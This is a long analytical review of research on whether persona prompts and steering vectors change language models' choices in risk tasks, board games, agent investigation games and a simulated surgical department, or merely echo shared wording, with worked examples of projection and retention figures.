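If rewording changes the size of persona effects even when the trait statement stays the same, a drop after paraphrasing may not come from losing the shared word. To check this in the chef example, a researcher could rewrite the sentence just as heavily but keep "risk-taking". A similar drop in acceptance would suggest that the rewriting itself caused it.

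The researchers also inserted single trait statements into full profiles or replaced one field in them. Before the later training, an attribute in a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Deleting an adjective from a long biography may therefore change little because the adjective had little effect there to begin with, so high retention would not show that the biography had induced the trait. Zhou and colleagues also left out profiles whose remaining text repeated the edited attribute, which is a sensible check before any deletion. They caution that the shrinkage could come from the prompt's length or the statement's position, and that effects this small are sensitive to numerical rounding.

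### Disguising the task instead of the persona

Rewriting the task can also reduce the overlap. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) did this with classic psychology experiments, mainly to test whether models were repeating famous results from their training data. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. Bose crossed these conditions with three persona settings: none, high agreeableness ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") and low agreeableness ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others"). The persona wording stayed the same across the task versions.

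One task was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. The invented version used strings of symbols. When the prompt named the experiment, models gave the group's wrong answer this often:

| Model | Persona | Textbook task | Invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.4% | 0.0% |
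| Llama 3.3 70B | High agreeableness | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | None | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | High agreeableness | 96.7% | 85.8% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the agreeable persona had a large effect on the textbook task and almost none on the invented symbol task. The persona included the phrase "values group harmony" in both, so those words alone were not enough to produce conformity. Bose attributes the difference to the model recalling the textbook experiment. The symbol task was also harder for the Llama models, so the two tasks differed in more than familiarity.

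Bose reports that gpt-oss-120B retained 89% of its conformity when the task was disguised (85.8/96.7). This figure compares overall conformity rates, which do not isolate the persona's effect because the model often conformed without a persona. Subtracting the rates without a persona gives a persona effect of 13.4 points on the textbook task and 46.6 points on the invented one. In log-odds, the effects are 1.77 and 2.24. Disguising the task therefore increased the persona's effect by a factor of about 3.5 in points but only 1.3 in log-odds.

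The skeptical, low-agreeableness persona changed choices in the framing problem, where the model chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble, described either as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the textbook experiment and gave no persona, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure outcome 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a difference of about 62 points. With the persona, the difference reversed to −32 points. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the persona reduced the choice of the sure outcome from nearly 100% to around 50% under both descriptions.

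The skeptical persona doesn't mention risk, money or lives, so shared vocabulary is a weak explanation for these changes. A risk trait is not an obvious explanation either. The phrase "comfortable disagreeing with others" may have led the model to reject whatever answer seemed standard. Each version of the problem also used only one scenario.

In other tasks, the persona's wording is much closer to the measured choice. When another participant made a costly request, gpt-oss-120B agreed 100% of the time as the agreeable persona and about 0% as the disagreeable one, whether or not that participant had first done it a favor. A model told to play a "cooperative" character is close to following an instruction when it complies. Bose accepts that the personas overlap with several of the outcomes and treats all the persona results as effects of two specific sentences. The study's design includes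 a version that describes behavior instead of using the adjectives, but Bose has not yet run it.

Bose also proposes a control that most persona experiments lack: a persona with a name but no traits. In a task about dividing points between two groups, when the prompt named the textbook experiment, gpt-oss-120B refused to answer 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% as the agreeable persona and 1.9% as the disagreeable one. The two opposite descriptions had almost the same effect, so having any persona may have been enough to reduce refusals. For the chef, the equivalent control is "You are a chef." If that sentence alone raised acceptance from 50% to 60%, it would account for 10 of the 15 points that remain after deleting the adjectives, and the story about the restaurant would account for only 5.

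## Removing surface cues inside the model

Researchers who can edit a model's internal activations can remove a surface cue without rewriting the persona. They represent the persona text's effect on the activations as a list of numbers and subtract the part that matches the cue. Kocielnik and colleagues did this for risk-taking, comparing short descriptions of a bold person with direct instructions about how to play a card game.

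### Building a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a difference between two sets of these lists. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the model on text that favors risk and record the activations at the last token.
2. Do the same with text that favors caution.
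3. Average each set and subtract the cautious average from the risky one.
4. Rescale the result to a length of 1.

The researchers then give the model a new prompt, such as the card task, and add the vector while the model reads it:

h′ = h + ασv

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the vector, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along v, and α is the dose. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly used a dose of 1 and added the vector at a series of middle layers. They ran each test twice, once adding the vector and once subtracting it, and the swing is the difference between the two results. If the log-odds of a risky answer are 0.5 in one run and −0.3 in the other, the swing is 0.8.

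The card-task prompt contains none of the text used to build the vector, so the model can't repeat a word from that text. But surface cues can still get into the vector. If the risky texts also ask for more cards than the cautious texts do, subtraction leaves that difference in the vector along with the difference in risk. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words and answer format, and that the vector may encode any of these differences.

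### Four sources of risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine ways of building a risk vector, which fall into four groups.

Task instructions specify how the model should play. One command begins "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", and the opposite command is to flip very few cards. Another instruction is a statement in which the model commits to "a gain-seeking strategy" or "a loss-averse strategy". Both types of instruction also have versions for the balloon task.

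Vectors can be built from the model's own choices, without a written description of risk. The researchers showed the model 32 versions of the card game with different payoffs and numbers of loss cards. They ranked the versions by the average number of cards the model would turn, then subtracted the average activations for the lower half from those for the upper half. A variant used 60 versions and a simple classifier. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) had already derived a risk vector from a model's own choices.

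Risk dispositions describe a person and mention neither task. This group includes the "risk-seeking and bold" persona and its cautious opposite. For this vector, the model answered 12 everyday questions in character, such as how it handles a looming deadline, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers. Some answers were poor material, such as when OLMo, one of the models, began by explaining that an AI has no free afternoons. The other two methods in this group use descriptions of risky habits and of thrill-seeking.

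Big Five profiles describe someone with the pattern of traits behind the BFI risk score. One method uses the 15-phrase profile from the overlap audit. This profile avoids words such as "risk" and "gamble" but includes "intellectually adventurous", "highly bold" and "impulsive", so it still has some semantic overlap with risk-taking. The other method adds and subtracts five separate trait vectors, using adjectives such as "gregarious" and "unconventional".

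### Comparison with random directions

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured choices with the Columbia Card Task and the balloon task, and self-reports with the BFI-44 and DOSPERT.

Pushing a model's activations in any direction can change its answers a little. To find out how much, the researchers injected eight random directions into each model at the same dose. They measured effects in units of the standard deviation of the resulting swings, here called a control SD. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 control SDs from the average random swing.

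This is stricter than testing whether an effect differs from zero. Each result averaged 20 conditions, which varied the vector's construction, the layers and an unrelated role such as a makeup artist. With that much averaging, a test against zero could detect a shift of a fraction of a card.

The unit also makes models comparable. On the card task, swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random directions produced a similar gap. The adjustment failed for DOSPERT, where a model's response to random directions did not track its response to the real vectors, so the pooled DOSPERT results are less reliable.

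The table gives the median effects in control SDs. Each count covers every combination of method, model and task in the group.

| Source of the vector | Choice results beyond the control | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
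| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The "risk-seeking and bold" vector and the Big Five profile changed how the models described themselves but had no detectable effect on their choices. This matches the gap between self-description and choices that Han and colleagues found with persona prompts. Raising the dose to 8 for four of the five descriptive methods didn't close the gap. Below a dose of 3, the only effects on choices that stood out from those of the random directions were the opposite of what was intended, with Qwen becoming more cautious in the card task.

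The vectors built from the models' own choices were the strongest, but they don't seem to represent a general taste for risk. A vector built from one task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other. For example, one built from the balloon task moved the log-odds of a risky answer by 1.63 in that task and by 0.03 in the card task. A trait effect should extend to both tasks, so this vector seems to encode how to answer one game.

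Task instructions were the only group that changed both choices and self-reports. However, telling the model to take maximum risks also tells it to give a large number of cards, which is the number the task scores.

### Twelve surface-cue directions

To separate risk from such cues, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more vectors in the same way, each from texts that differ in a surface feature of the tasks or questionnaires.

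| Feature | Texts compared |
|---|---|
| Quantity in the card task | "Always turn over many cards" / "few cards" |
| Quantity in the balloon task | "Always make many pumps" / "few pumps" |
| Quantity without a task | "Always choose a large number" / "a small number" |
| Quantity as a fact | Someone counted 47 books / 2 books |
| Task nouns | 12 cards from a deck / 12 boxes from a crate |
| Bare numerals | High numbers such as 32 / low numbers such as 0 |
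| Numerals at the point of decision | The same numbers, where the model gives its card-task answer |
| Rating format | A request to rate a statement from 1 to 5 / ordinary prose |
| Agreement with risk descriptions | A high rating / a low rating |
| Agreement with thrill-seeking descriptions | A high rating / a low rating |
| Agreement with DOSPERT items | A high rating / a low rating |
| Agreement with BFI items | A high rating / a low rating |

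The researchers first injected each cue on its own. The "many cards" vector moved the card task by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the command to take maximum risks. The "many pumps" vector moved the balloon task by 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the balloon version of the command. Neither quantity instruction mentions risk, gain or loss.

The task-noun vector had no detectable effect on either the task or the questionnaire, as noted in the overlap audit. An instruction to choose a large quantity was therefore a much stronger cue than a topic word from the task. This result is closer to instruction-following than to keyword priming, as this report uses those terms.

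The command's vector was also more similar to the vector for the "many cards" instruction than to that of the statement of intent, even though the command and the statement are both about taking risks and the "many cards" instruction is about quantity. The difference in cosine similarity was between 0.07 and 0.14 in all four models.

### Subtracting a cue by projection

Projection removes from a steering vector whatever it shares with a cue:

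v′ = v − (v · q)q

Here v is the steering vector and q is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v · q measures how far v extends along q. Subtracting that amount of q from v leaves a vector at right angles to q.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the first number measures an instruction to choose a large quantity, and the second measures everything else in the command. The cue is q = (1, 0) and the command is v = (1, 3). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, so projection gives:

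v′ = (1, 3) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 3)

Projection shortens the vector from √10, or 3.16, to 3, a loss of 5%, but it can reduce the vector's effect much more. If each unit of the first number raises the log-odds of choosing many cards by 1.3, and each unit of the second raises them by 0.3, the original command adds 1.3 + 0.9 = 2.2. After projection it adds 0.9, a loss of 59%.

These numbers match a result in the paper, where one removal shortened task-instruction vectors by 5% and reduced their effect by 59%. Removing a small part of a vector can therefore remove most of its effect if the model's answer is especially sensitive to that part.

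A steering vector can also follow answer labels more than the judgments they stand for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers built each vector with A, B and C always standing for those judgments in that order, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. Averaged across models, the vectors followed the old letters more than the intended judgments under all five new assignments.

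Gao and colleagues used projection to isolate the part of the vector that affects the choice of letter. That part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the vector's effect on that choice. In a dataset of moral judgments, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letters.

Kocielnik and colleagues had 12 cue directions to remove. Some overlapped, so subtracting them one by one would have removed the shared parts more than once. For each layer, they therefore converted the directions into a set at right angles to one another and subtracted all of those.

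### Retention after removing the cues

With all 12 directions removed, task instructions retained 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). Vectors from the model's own choices retained 74% (69% to 80%). Removing only some of the cues from the task instructions gave these results:

| Cues removed from task instructions | Effect on choices retained |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 32% |
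| Two quantity cues | 43% |
| Numerals | 58% |
| Rating format | 100% |
| Task nouns | 102% |

Most of the loss came from removing quantity cues, and none came from removing task nouns. The numeral result is harder to interpret because bare numerals had little similarity to the command's vector, yet removing the numeral directions still reduced the effect by 42%. As in the two-number example, a small shared component may matter a lot when the answer is itself a number.

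The remaining 32% of the effect on choices was too small to distinguish from the effect of a random direction. Across removal doses from 0.5 to 8, the average effect on choices stayed between 1.1 and 2.2 control standard deviations. The same instructions kept about 60% of their effect on self-reports, well beyond the control. With the cues removed, the instructions had effects similar to those of the personality descriptions.

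The researchers also compared the vectors that move choices with those that move self-reports and found them nearly unrelated. Removing the directions that move self-reports left intact 97% of the task instructions' effect on choices and 92% of the own-choice effect. A persona's success on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that it will change a model's choices, even when the questionnaire shares no words with the persona.

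Removing the cues from the model's activations, instead of from the vector, nearly eliminated the vector's effect on self-reports, while removing 12 random directions did not. But removing the cues also shifted answers when no vector was present, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to give a rating at all.

### Quantity as part of the risky policy

The 32% figure is hard to interpret, mainly because turning many cards is how a player takes risks in this game. Even a model that interpreted "be bold" perfectly would have to convert boldness into a large number. If projection removes that step, it removes part of the behavior the researchers wanted to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues "may express part of the intended task policy".

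The statement of intent suggests that this happened to some extent. Its risky and cautious versions differ only in "gain-seeking" and "loss-averse", and neither phrase mentions taking many cards. The introduction mentions quantity, but it is the same in both versions and should largely cancel in the subtraction. Yet at the main dose, the card-task version of this vector retained only 37% of its effect. The quantity component probably came from the model inferring what a gain-seeking player would do. The command's vector retained 17%, and the command explicitly requests many cards.

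The own-choice vectors support the same conclusion. They come from the model's decisions, with no text about risk, so an authored phrase can't explain the 26% they lost. Some of that loss probably reflects a general tendency to choose large numbers, which raises the risk score in these games.

Researchers could separate risk from quantity by asking how many cards the model will leave face down, so that a bold player should give a small number. With this question, a vector that encoded only "choose a large number" would make the model look more cautious, while one that encoded a preference for risk would make it look bolder.

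### How averaging changes the figure

The paper reports that 32% of the effect remains after removal in one analysis and 14% in another, both at a dose of 1. The figures differ because the researchers combine the vectors differently. The 32% is an average of the retention of each vector in each model, with more weight given to precise estimates. The 14% is the average effect after removal divided by the average effect before it, so vectors with large effects count for more.

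The average of two vectors' retentions can differ from the retention of their combined effect. Suppose one vector's effect falls from 10 to 1 and another's from 2 to 1. Their retentions are 10% and 50%, which average 30%, but their combined effect falls from 12 to 2, a retention of 17%. In the experiment, the command had a larger effect than the statement of intent and a lower retention, so the combined retention was lower than the average.

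Twelve directions can't cover every surface feature, and any cue left in the vector would push the estimate the other way by inflating retention. Because projection probably also removes part of the risky policy, the true contribution of risk could be above or below 32%. The researchers conclude that their findings are, if anything, understated, which would follow if projection removed only surface cues.

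### The same texts as prompts

A persona experiment puts words in a prompt, so Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models seven of their texts as system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. They compared the effects on choices and self-reports using the behavioral share:

behavioral share = b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the swing in choices and s is the swing in self-reports. A text that moves choices by 1 and self-reports by 3 has a share of 0.25. The share is 0.5 when both move equally, 1 when only choices move, and negative when choices move in the unintended direction.

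| Text | Median share as a prompt | Median share as a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Dispositional text | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The dispositional texts were the risky habits, the thrill-seeking description and the Big Five profile, but not the "risk-seeking and bold" persona. When used as prompts, task instructions shifted choices and self-reports about equally, while descriptions of a person mostly shifted self-reports. The texts ranked in broadly the same order as prompts and as vectors (rank correlation 0.62), although the agreement was not significant within any single model.

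The 0.15 share compares a text's effect on choices with its effect on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how large either effect is. A text with a large effect on choices and an even larger one on self-reports would also score 0.15. The share therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that dispositional text moves choices little even at full strength. At the main dose, the thrill-seeking vector had about 1% of the matching persona prompt's effect on choices, and at the highest dose only 7%. A near-zero result for this vector therefore can't show that the prompt has no effect on choices.

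When used as a prompt, every dispositional text, including the Big Five profile, moved choices towards risk in every model. This could be a weak trait effect or the result of semantic overlap. The researchers removed cues only from vectors, so the profile prompt still contained "bold" and "impulsive".

### From vectors to persona prompts

Steering and prompting may also work differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models a persona as a hypothesis. A steering vector changes how probable the persona is before any text is given, while text in the prompt adds evidence for it. The two effects add in log-odds. A formula based on this idea predicted how often Llama-3.1-8B gave answers typical of several personas (average correlation 0.98). If the account also holds for risk, a cue could have a different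 weight in a prompt than in a vector.

Prompting and steering differ more clearly in contextual entrainment, which requires a word in the prompt, because a steering vector adds no words. The task-noun result therefore doesn't rule out keyword priming by the word "cards" in a persona prompt. It shows only that a vector made from the contrast between card and box vocabulary did not change the answers.

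The balloon results need extra care because the models rarely answered that task with a bare number. The permitted answers received only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% in the card task. The researchers calculated the log-odds within that 4%, so the balloon effects describe answers the models would seldom give.

Each model made single decisions rather than carrying out long agent tasks, and the researchers needed open models because developers of frontier systems don't provide access to activations. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives one reason for caution in extending the results. It steered a 35-billion-parameter model that could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. The vector intended to change risk calibration shifted that measure by only 0.40 standard deviations, but shifted the measure of autonomy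 by 1.29.

Other traits may also affect choices more easily than risk does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that vectors for hand-written traits changed a model's strategic choices, although what the model said sometimes didn't match how it played. The paper also reports that prompts shift the same internal directions as the vectors do. Removing cues from those vectors would show whether their effect on choices depends on surface wording as much as the card-game command's effect does.

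## Personas that name an available action

The "many cards" instruction affected choices because it named the kind of answer that the card task scores. A persona can affect choices in the same way when a task offers a fixed list of actions. If one action is "talk" and the persona "prefers conversation", the model can match the description to that action without taking on any broader character.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tests personas in three investigation games with the same structure but different stories. The model plays a student investigating a disease outbreak, an engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios. At every turn, the model chooses one of four kinds of action: read, talk, test or move. It can use each document, character or test only once per stage,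 so it has to be selective.

The ten personas describe styles of learning, such as methodical, social or hands-on. Each description stays the same in all three games and comes with a short reminder for each stage. The researchers ran every persona through every scenario three times on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

### The story outweighed the persona

The story had a large effect on what the models did. These are GPT-4o's average shares of each action, with moves making up the rest:

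| Story | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each action the story and the persona explained. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times more than the persona did. The exception was Llama's movement between locations, where the persona explained 25% and the story 21%.

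In the computer game, all three models did better when they read more, but in the disease game GPT-4o did worse when it talked more (correlation −0.29). The models' habits in each story were therefore not simply good tactics.

The 5-to-31 range depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. Half of the ten personas don't imply any one action, and more pointed descriptions might have explained more. Personas also affected behavior within a story. A program trained to guess the persona from 16 measures of behavior was right 32% of the time within the same game, against 10% by chance. When the researchers trained it on one game and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%, so most personas changed behavior in ways that did not carry over to a new story.

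### Finding the descriptions that carried over

To find the exceptions, Wang and colleagues calculated a consistency index for each persona. They first measured how far the persona moved each of the 16 behaviors from the average for that game. They then correlated these 16 differences between each pair of games and averaged the three correlations. For the social persona on GPT-4o, the index is:

(−0.23 + 0.13 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.22

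The social persona had the highest average index across the three models, 0.44. Its description includes the phrase "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", which points to the action "talk". The researchers call such links behavioral anchors.

However, they formally define an anchor as a behavior that the persona moves by more than 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction in all three games, regardless of wording. The social persona had six anchors in Llama, and a persona focused on the big picture had none. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in the consistency index. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both measures come from the same behavior. A persona that moves many behaviors in the same direction in every game will tend to score high on both.

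Counting the action words in each description is a more direct test of the wording. The count did not significantly predict how well a persona could be recognized in a new game (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.55), but with only ten personas, a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance. Recognition accuracy was 16.2% for the five personas with the most action words and 13.1% for five random ones, so the count may have some predictive value.

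The word list also leaves out "move", the name of one of the four actions. The text of a quick, intuitive persona includes "move on" and "move efficiently", although Wang and colleagues cite this persona as proof that a description can carry over with no action words at all. The overlap audit described earlier would flag both phrases, even though they use "move" in a different sense.

An exact match did not guarantee consistency either. The hands-on persona "learns best by doing and testing", and "testing" contains the name of the action "test". The persona's index was 0.65 in Llama and 0.27 in GPT-4o, but −0.21 in GPT-OSS.

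### Rewriting the social persona

Until this point, the role of wording had only been inferred from finished runs. Wang and colleagues then tested it with GPT-4o by replacing the social persona's "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They ran each version 63 times. The consistency index fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which the paper reports as a 95% reduction.

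The effect on talking itself was smaller. The scores below show how far the persona raised talking above the game's average, in standard deviations:

| Story | Original persona | Rewritten persona | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 0.31 | 0.12 | 39% |
| Computer fault | 0.88 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Diamond theft | 0.72 | 0.15 | 21% |

The rewritten persona still talked more than average in every game. The 95% drop was also from an index of only 0.22, which was not clearly above chance. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, the index exceeded 0.33 about 5% of the time. Most of the drop came from one pair of games, the computer fault and the diamond theft.

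The original persona never uses the word "talk", so the experiment removed semantic overlap rather than a repeated action name. It also replaced a fairly plain instruction in the reminder, to "start with conversations to get oriented", with a much vaguer one, to begin with "collaborative sense-making". This change from everyday English to academic jargon may by itself have weakened the persona. A better control would be as plain as the original, such as "You like to know how other people see a problem."

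A second rewrite, of a persona that tries to cover every source, lowered its index from 0.86 to 0.37. But another table in the same paper lists the original persona's index as about zero on GPT-4o, so the size of this drop is hard to trust.

### Useful control, ambiguous trait

Someone who wants an agent to consult people before reading files can use this result directly. Wang and colleagues recommend naming concrete actions in the persona, but even that has limits. When they told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions of one type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game. The exception was the instruction to test in the diamond theft game, where the model already tested a lot. How far the model complied still depended on the story.

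The model may have chosen "talk" because the word matches "conversation" in the persona, rather than because the persona made it sociable. Consistency across stories would normally support a trait effect, but the new story kept the same action names, so a model that matched the words separately in each game would be just as consistent. A choice between a group course and studying alone would be a better test.

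In one experiment, Wang and colleagues renamed the actions, replacing "read" with "ACTION_ALPHA", "talk" with "ACTION_BETA" and so on. The story's effects persisted, and in the disease game talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions. These results concern the stories, however. Renaming the actions with the social persona in place would show whether the persona's effect depends on the action's name.

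### Direct instructions in a board game

A persona that names the desired move should work reliably if a match between words and actions were enough. Jain and Kumar (2026) tested this in *LUDOBENCH* with Ludo, a race game in which players roll a die, move four pieces home and send opponents' pieces back to the start by landing on them. They gave six models 480 board positions, each with a particular choice to make.

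The aggressive persona tells the model to "prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible", and the cautious one tells it to prioritize safe squares. On 40 of the boards, one piece can make a capture and another can reach a safe square. The models captured this often:

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 40% |
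| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 71% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 11% |

Telling Haiku to play safely raised its capture rate by 22 points, but the aggressive persona raised it by 18. A persona focused on getting home raised it by 9, and one focused on revenge raised it by 6. Haiku seems to have responded partly to having any persona, as gpt-oss-120B did when either of Bose's opposite personas reduced its refusals. In Scout and Gemma, both the aggressive and the cautious persona lowered captures. Comparing these two personas with each other is more informative, and their capture rates differed by 10 points or less in five of the six models.

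With 40 boards, a difference like Haiku's has a standard error of about 9 points, and Haiku's is one of 24 comparisons with the no-persona prompt on these boards. The exact size of the reversal therefore matters less than the fact that the aggressive persona generally did not produce many more captures than the cautious one.

The same persona could also have opposite effects on different boards. The aggressive persona raised Qwen-Plus's captures from 20% to 93% when the alternative was bringing a piece home, but lowered them from 42% to 15% when the alternative was a safe square.

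Several features of the task could explain this. The model must reply with a piece number, but the prompt doesn't list the legal moves, so the model has to work out from the positions which piece can capture. A mistake there prevents it from following the persona. The prompt also ends by asking for the best move to win, which may conflict with the persona. Finally, a capture can remove an opponent that threatens the player's own pieces, so even a cautious player sometimes has a reason to capture.

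Jain and Kumar conclude that most persona instructions had weak effects, and suggest that the persona focused on getting pieces home worked best because it gave a concrete goal. But the capture instruction was also concrete. When Qwen-Plus could either capture a piece or bring one home, it brought one home 80% of the time without a persona, and the home-focused persona raised that only to 88%.

A high rate of matching actions can therefore be weak evidence of the persona's influence. DeepSeek-Chat chose the safe square 85% of the time under the cautious persona, but 90% of the time without a persona. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated story worlds, where the action the model chose without the persona fitted the persona at about 75% of decision points.

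### A questionnaire between the persona and the game

Most descriptions of people contain nothing about the moves in a board game. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) used 50 such descriptions, including those of a retired intelligence officer and a child laughing at a street performer. The game was PERIL, a world-conquest game similar to Risk. The models set the weights of rules such as "attack if you have more units than the defender", and a program then chose moves at random, favoring those with higher weights.

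In the direct method, a model read the persona and gave each rule a weight from 0 to 100. In the questionnaire method, it rated statements in character, without seeing the rules. One statement was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Strong agreement added two points to each of five rules, such as placing units next to the weakest player, and took two points from each of five opposite rules. The researchers converted the points into weights. A rule with 40% of its possible points got a weight of 24, compared with a default of 5.

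The results fit the persona descriptions better with the questionnaire than with direct weights. GPT-4o-mini had rated how strategic a thinker each persona was, using only its description. When GPT-4o answered the questionnaire, these ratings correlated with success in the game at 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 with direct weights. The relationships were weaker and less consistent for Llama 3 8B.

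The questionnaire links the personas to actions in the game. The description of an intelligence officer doesn't mention peripheral regions, but the questionnaire statement does, and the researchers had already decided which rules it would change. This removes the usual gap between self-report and behavior, because the self-report sets the behavior by design. GPT-4o's answers differed between personas in a way that mattered for the game, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o would have made different moves if it had played as those characters.

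The personas' final rankings were more consistent under the direct method, correlating at 0.52 between the two direct runs and 0.28 between the two questionnaire runs. Licato and colleagues found this counterintuitive. The direct method seems to have produced differences between personas that were fairly stable but only weakly related to the rated traits. Ratings of risk-taking mostly failed to predict success under either method, but this is weak evidence about overlap because taking risks need not help a player win.

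### Rules and traits in a simulated hospital

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, come closest to separating named actions from traits. They simulated a surgical department in which seven agents discuss patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck, and one agent, the chair, decides what to do. They changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy, keeping the 20 cases and the specialists' initial reports fixed.

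The researchers wrote each persona in two versions. The rules version prescribes conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly or shifting the decision to the family. The traits version describes only character, such as the autocratic chair's strong need for closure or the avoidant chair's fear of blame. The researchers excluded words such as "surgery", "operate", "test", "family", "delay" and "wait" from the traits version, which removed the most obvious overlap in wording with the decisions.

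| Chair | Measure | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic | Warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic | Plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Operates now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant | Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant | Involves the family in deciding | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

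The traits version retained 57% of the autocratic effect on operating now and 76% of the avoidant effect. In log-odds, it retained about 41% of the autocratic effect and 46% of the avoidant effect. The avoidant log-odds figure is especially uncertain because the chair operated in only one of 60 runs under the rules.

These results are good evidence that a persona can change choices without naming them. The autocratic traits don't favor surgery. The chair without a persona already intended surgery in every run and often wanted more tests first, so a chair in a hurry to decide would tend to operate at once. Some overlap in meaning remains, though, because in the avoidant description, the chair tends to freeze when a situation requires "one person's bold call", which comes close to describing a postponed decision.

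The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to either prompt alone. The traits version ran only twice per case, with DeepSeek V4 Pro making the decisions. A check with GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar effects on ten cases, but it used the rules version.

Other behaviors largely disappeared without the rules. The avoidant chair involved the family in 78% of runs when its rules said to, but in only 3 of 40 runs when its description said just that it liked to spread responsibility "across as many people as possible". Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress conduct that breaks medical norms unless the prompt asks for it. They also note that the rules may have worked because they named the actions, and cite the results of the three investigation games.

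Whether a persona's rules name an action doesn't fully explain the chair's choices. The autocratic chair had no rule to ignore warning signs, yet the share of signs it left unaddressed rose from 50% to 72%. The avoidant chair had rules to prefer the non-operative option, but it chose that option, conservative care, in only 2 of 60 runs, one more than the chair without a persona.

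## When shared wording undermines a conclusion

A critic of the bold persona's result, the rise from 40% to 70% in accepted gambles, can state the case against it in three premises:

1. The persona and the outcome text share words or meaning.
2. Shared wording can change a model's answers without inducing a trait.
3. The experiment did not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the trait.

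The critic concludes that the experiment does not establish a trait effect. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Each premise holds for only some experiments.

### Testing the premises

An audit can determine whether the first premise holds for shared words, but it can only estimate whether it holds for shared meaning. The overlap must also favor one option. The premise is false for Phelps and Russell's color labels if only shared words count. If shared meaning also counts, nearly every persona satisfies the premise, because researchers choose personas that are relevant to the task. The premise then no longer distinguishes a weak experiment from a good one.

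The second premise is only that wording can have this effect. The research on entrainment and leakage supports this for models, although none of it measured choices made in character. A critic who says the word "gamble" produced most of the 30-point rise is making a stronger claim and needs an estimate from the task itself to support it.

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people. In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977), 60 Princeton students took part in what looked like two unrelated studies. In the first, they named the background colors of slides while holding a word in memory. Four of the ten words named traits. In the second, they read about Donald, who had shot the Colorado rapids, piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats, and rarely changed his mind. A reader could call him adventurous or reckless, persistent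 or stubborn.

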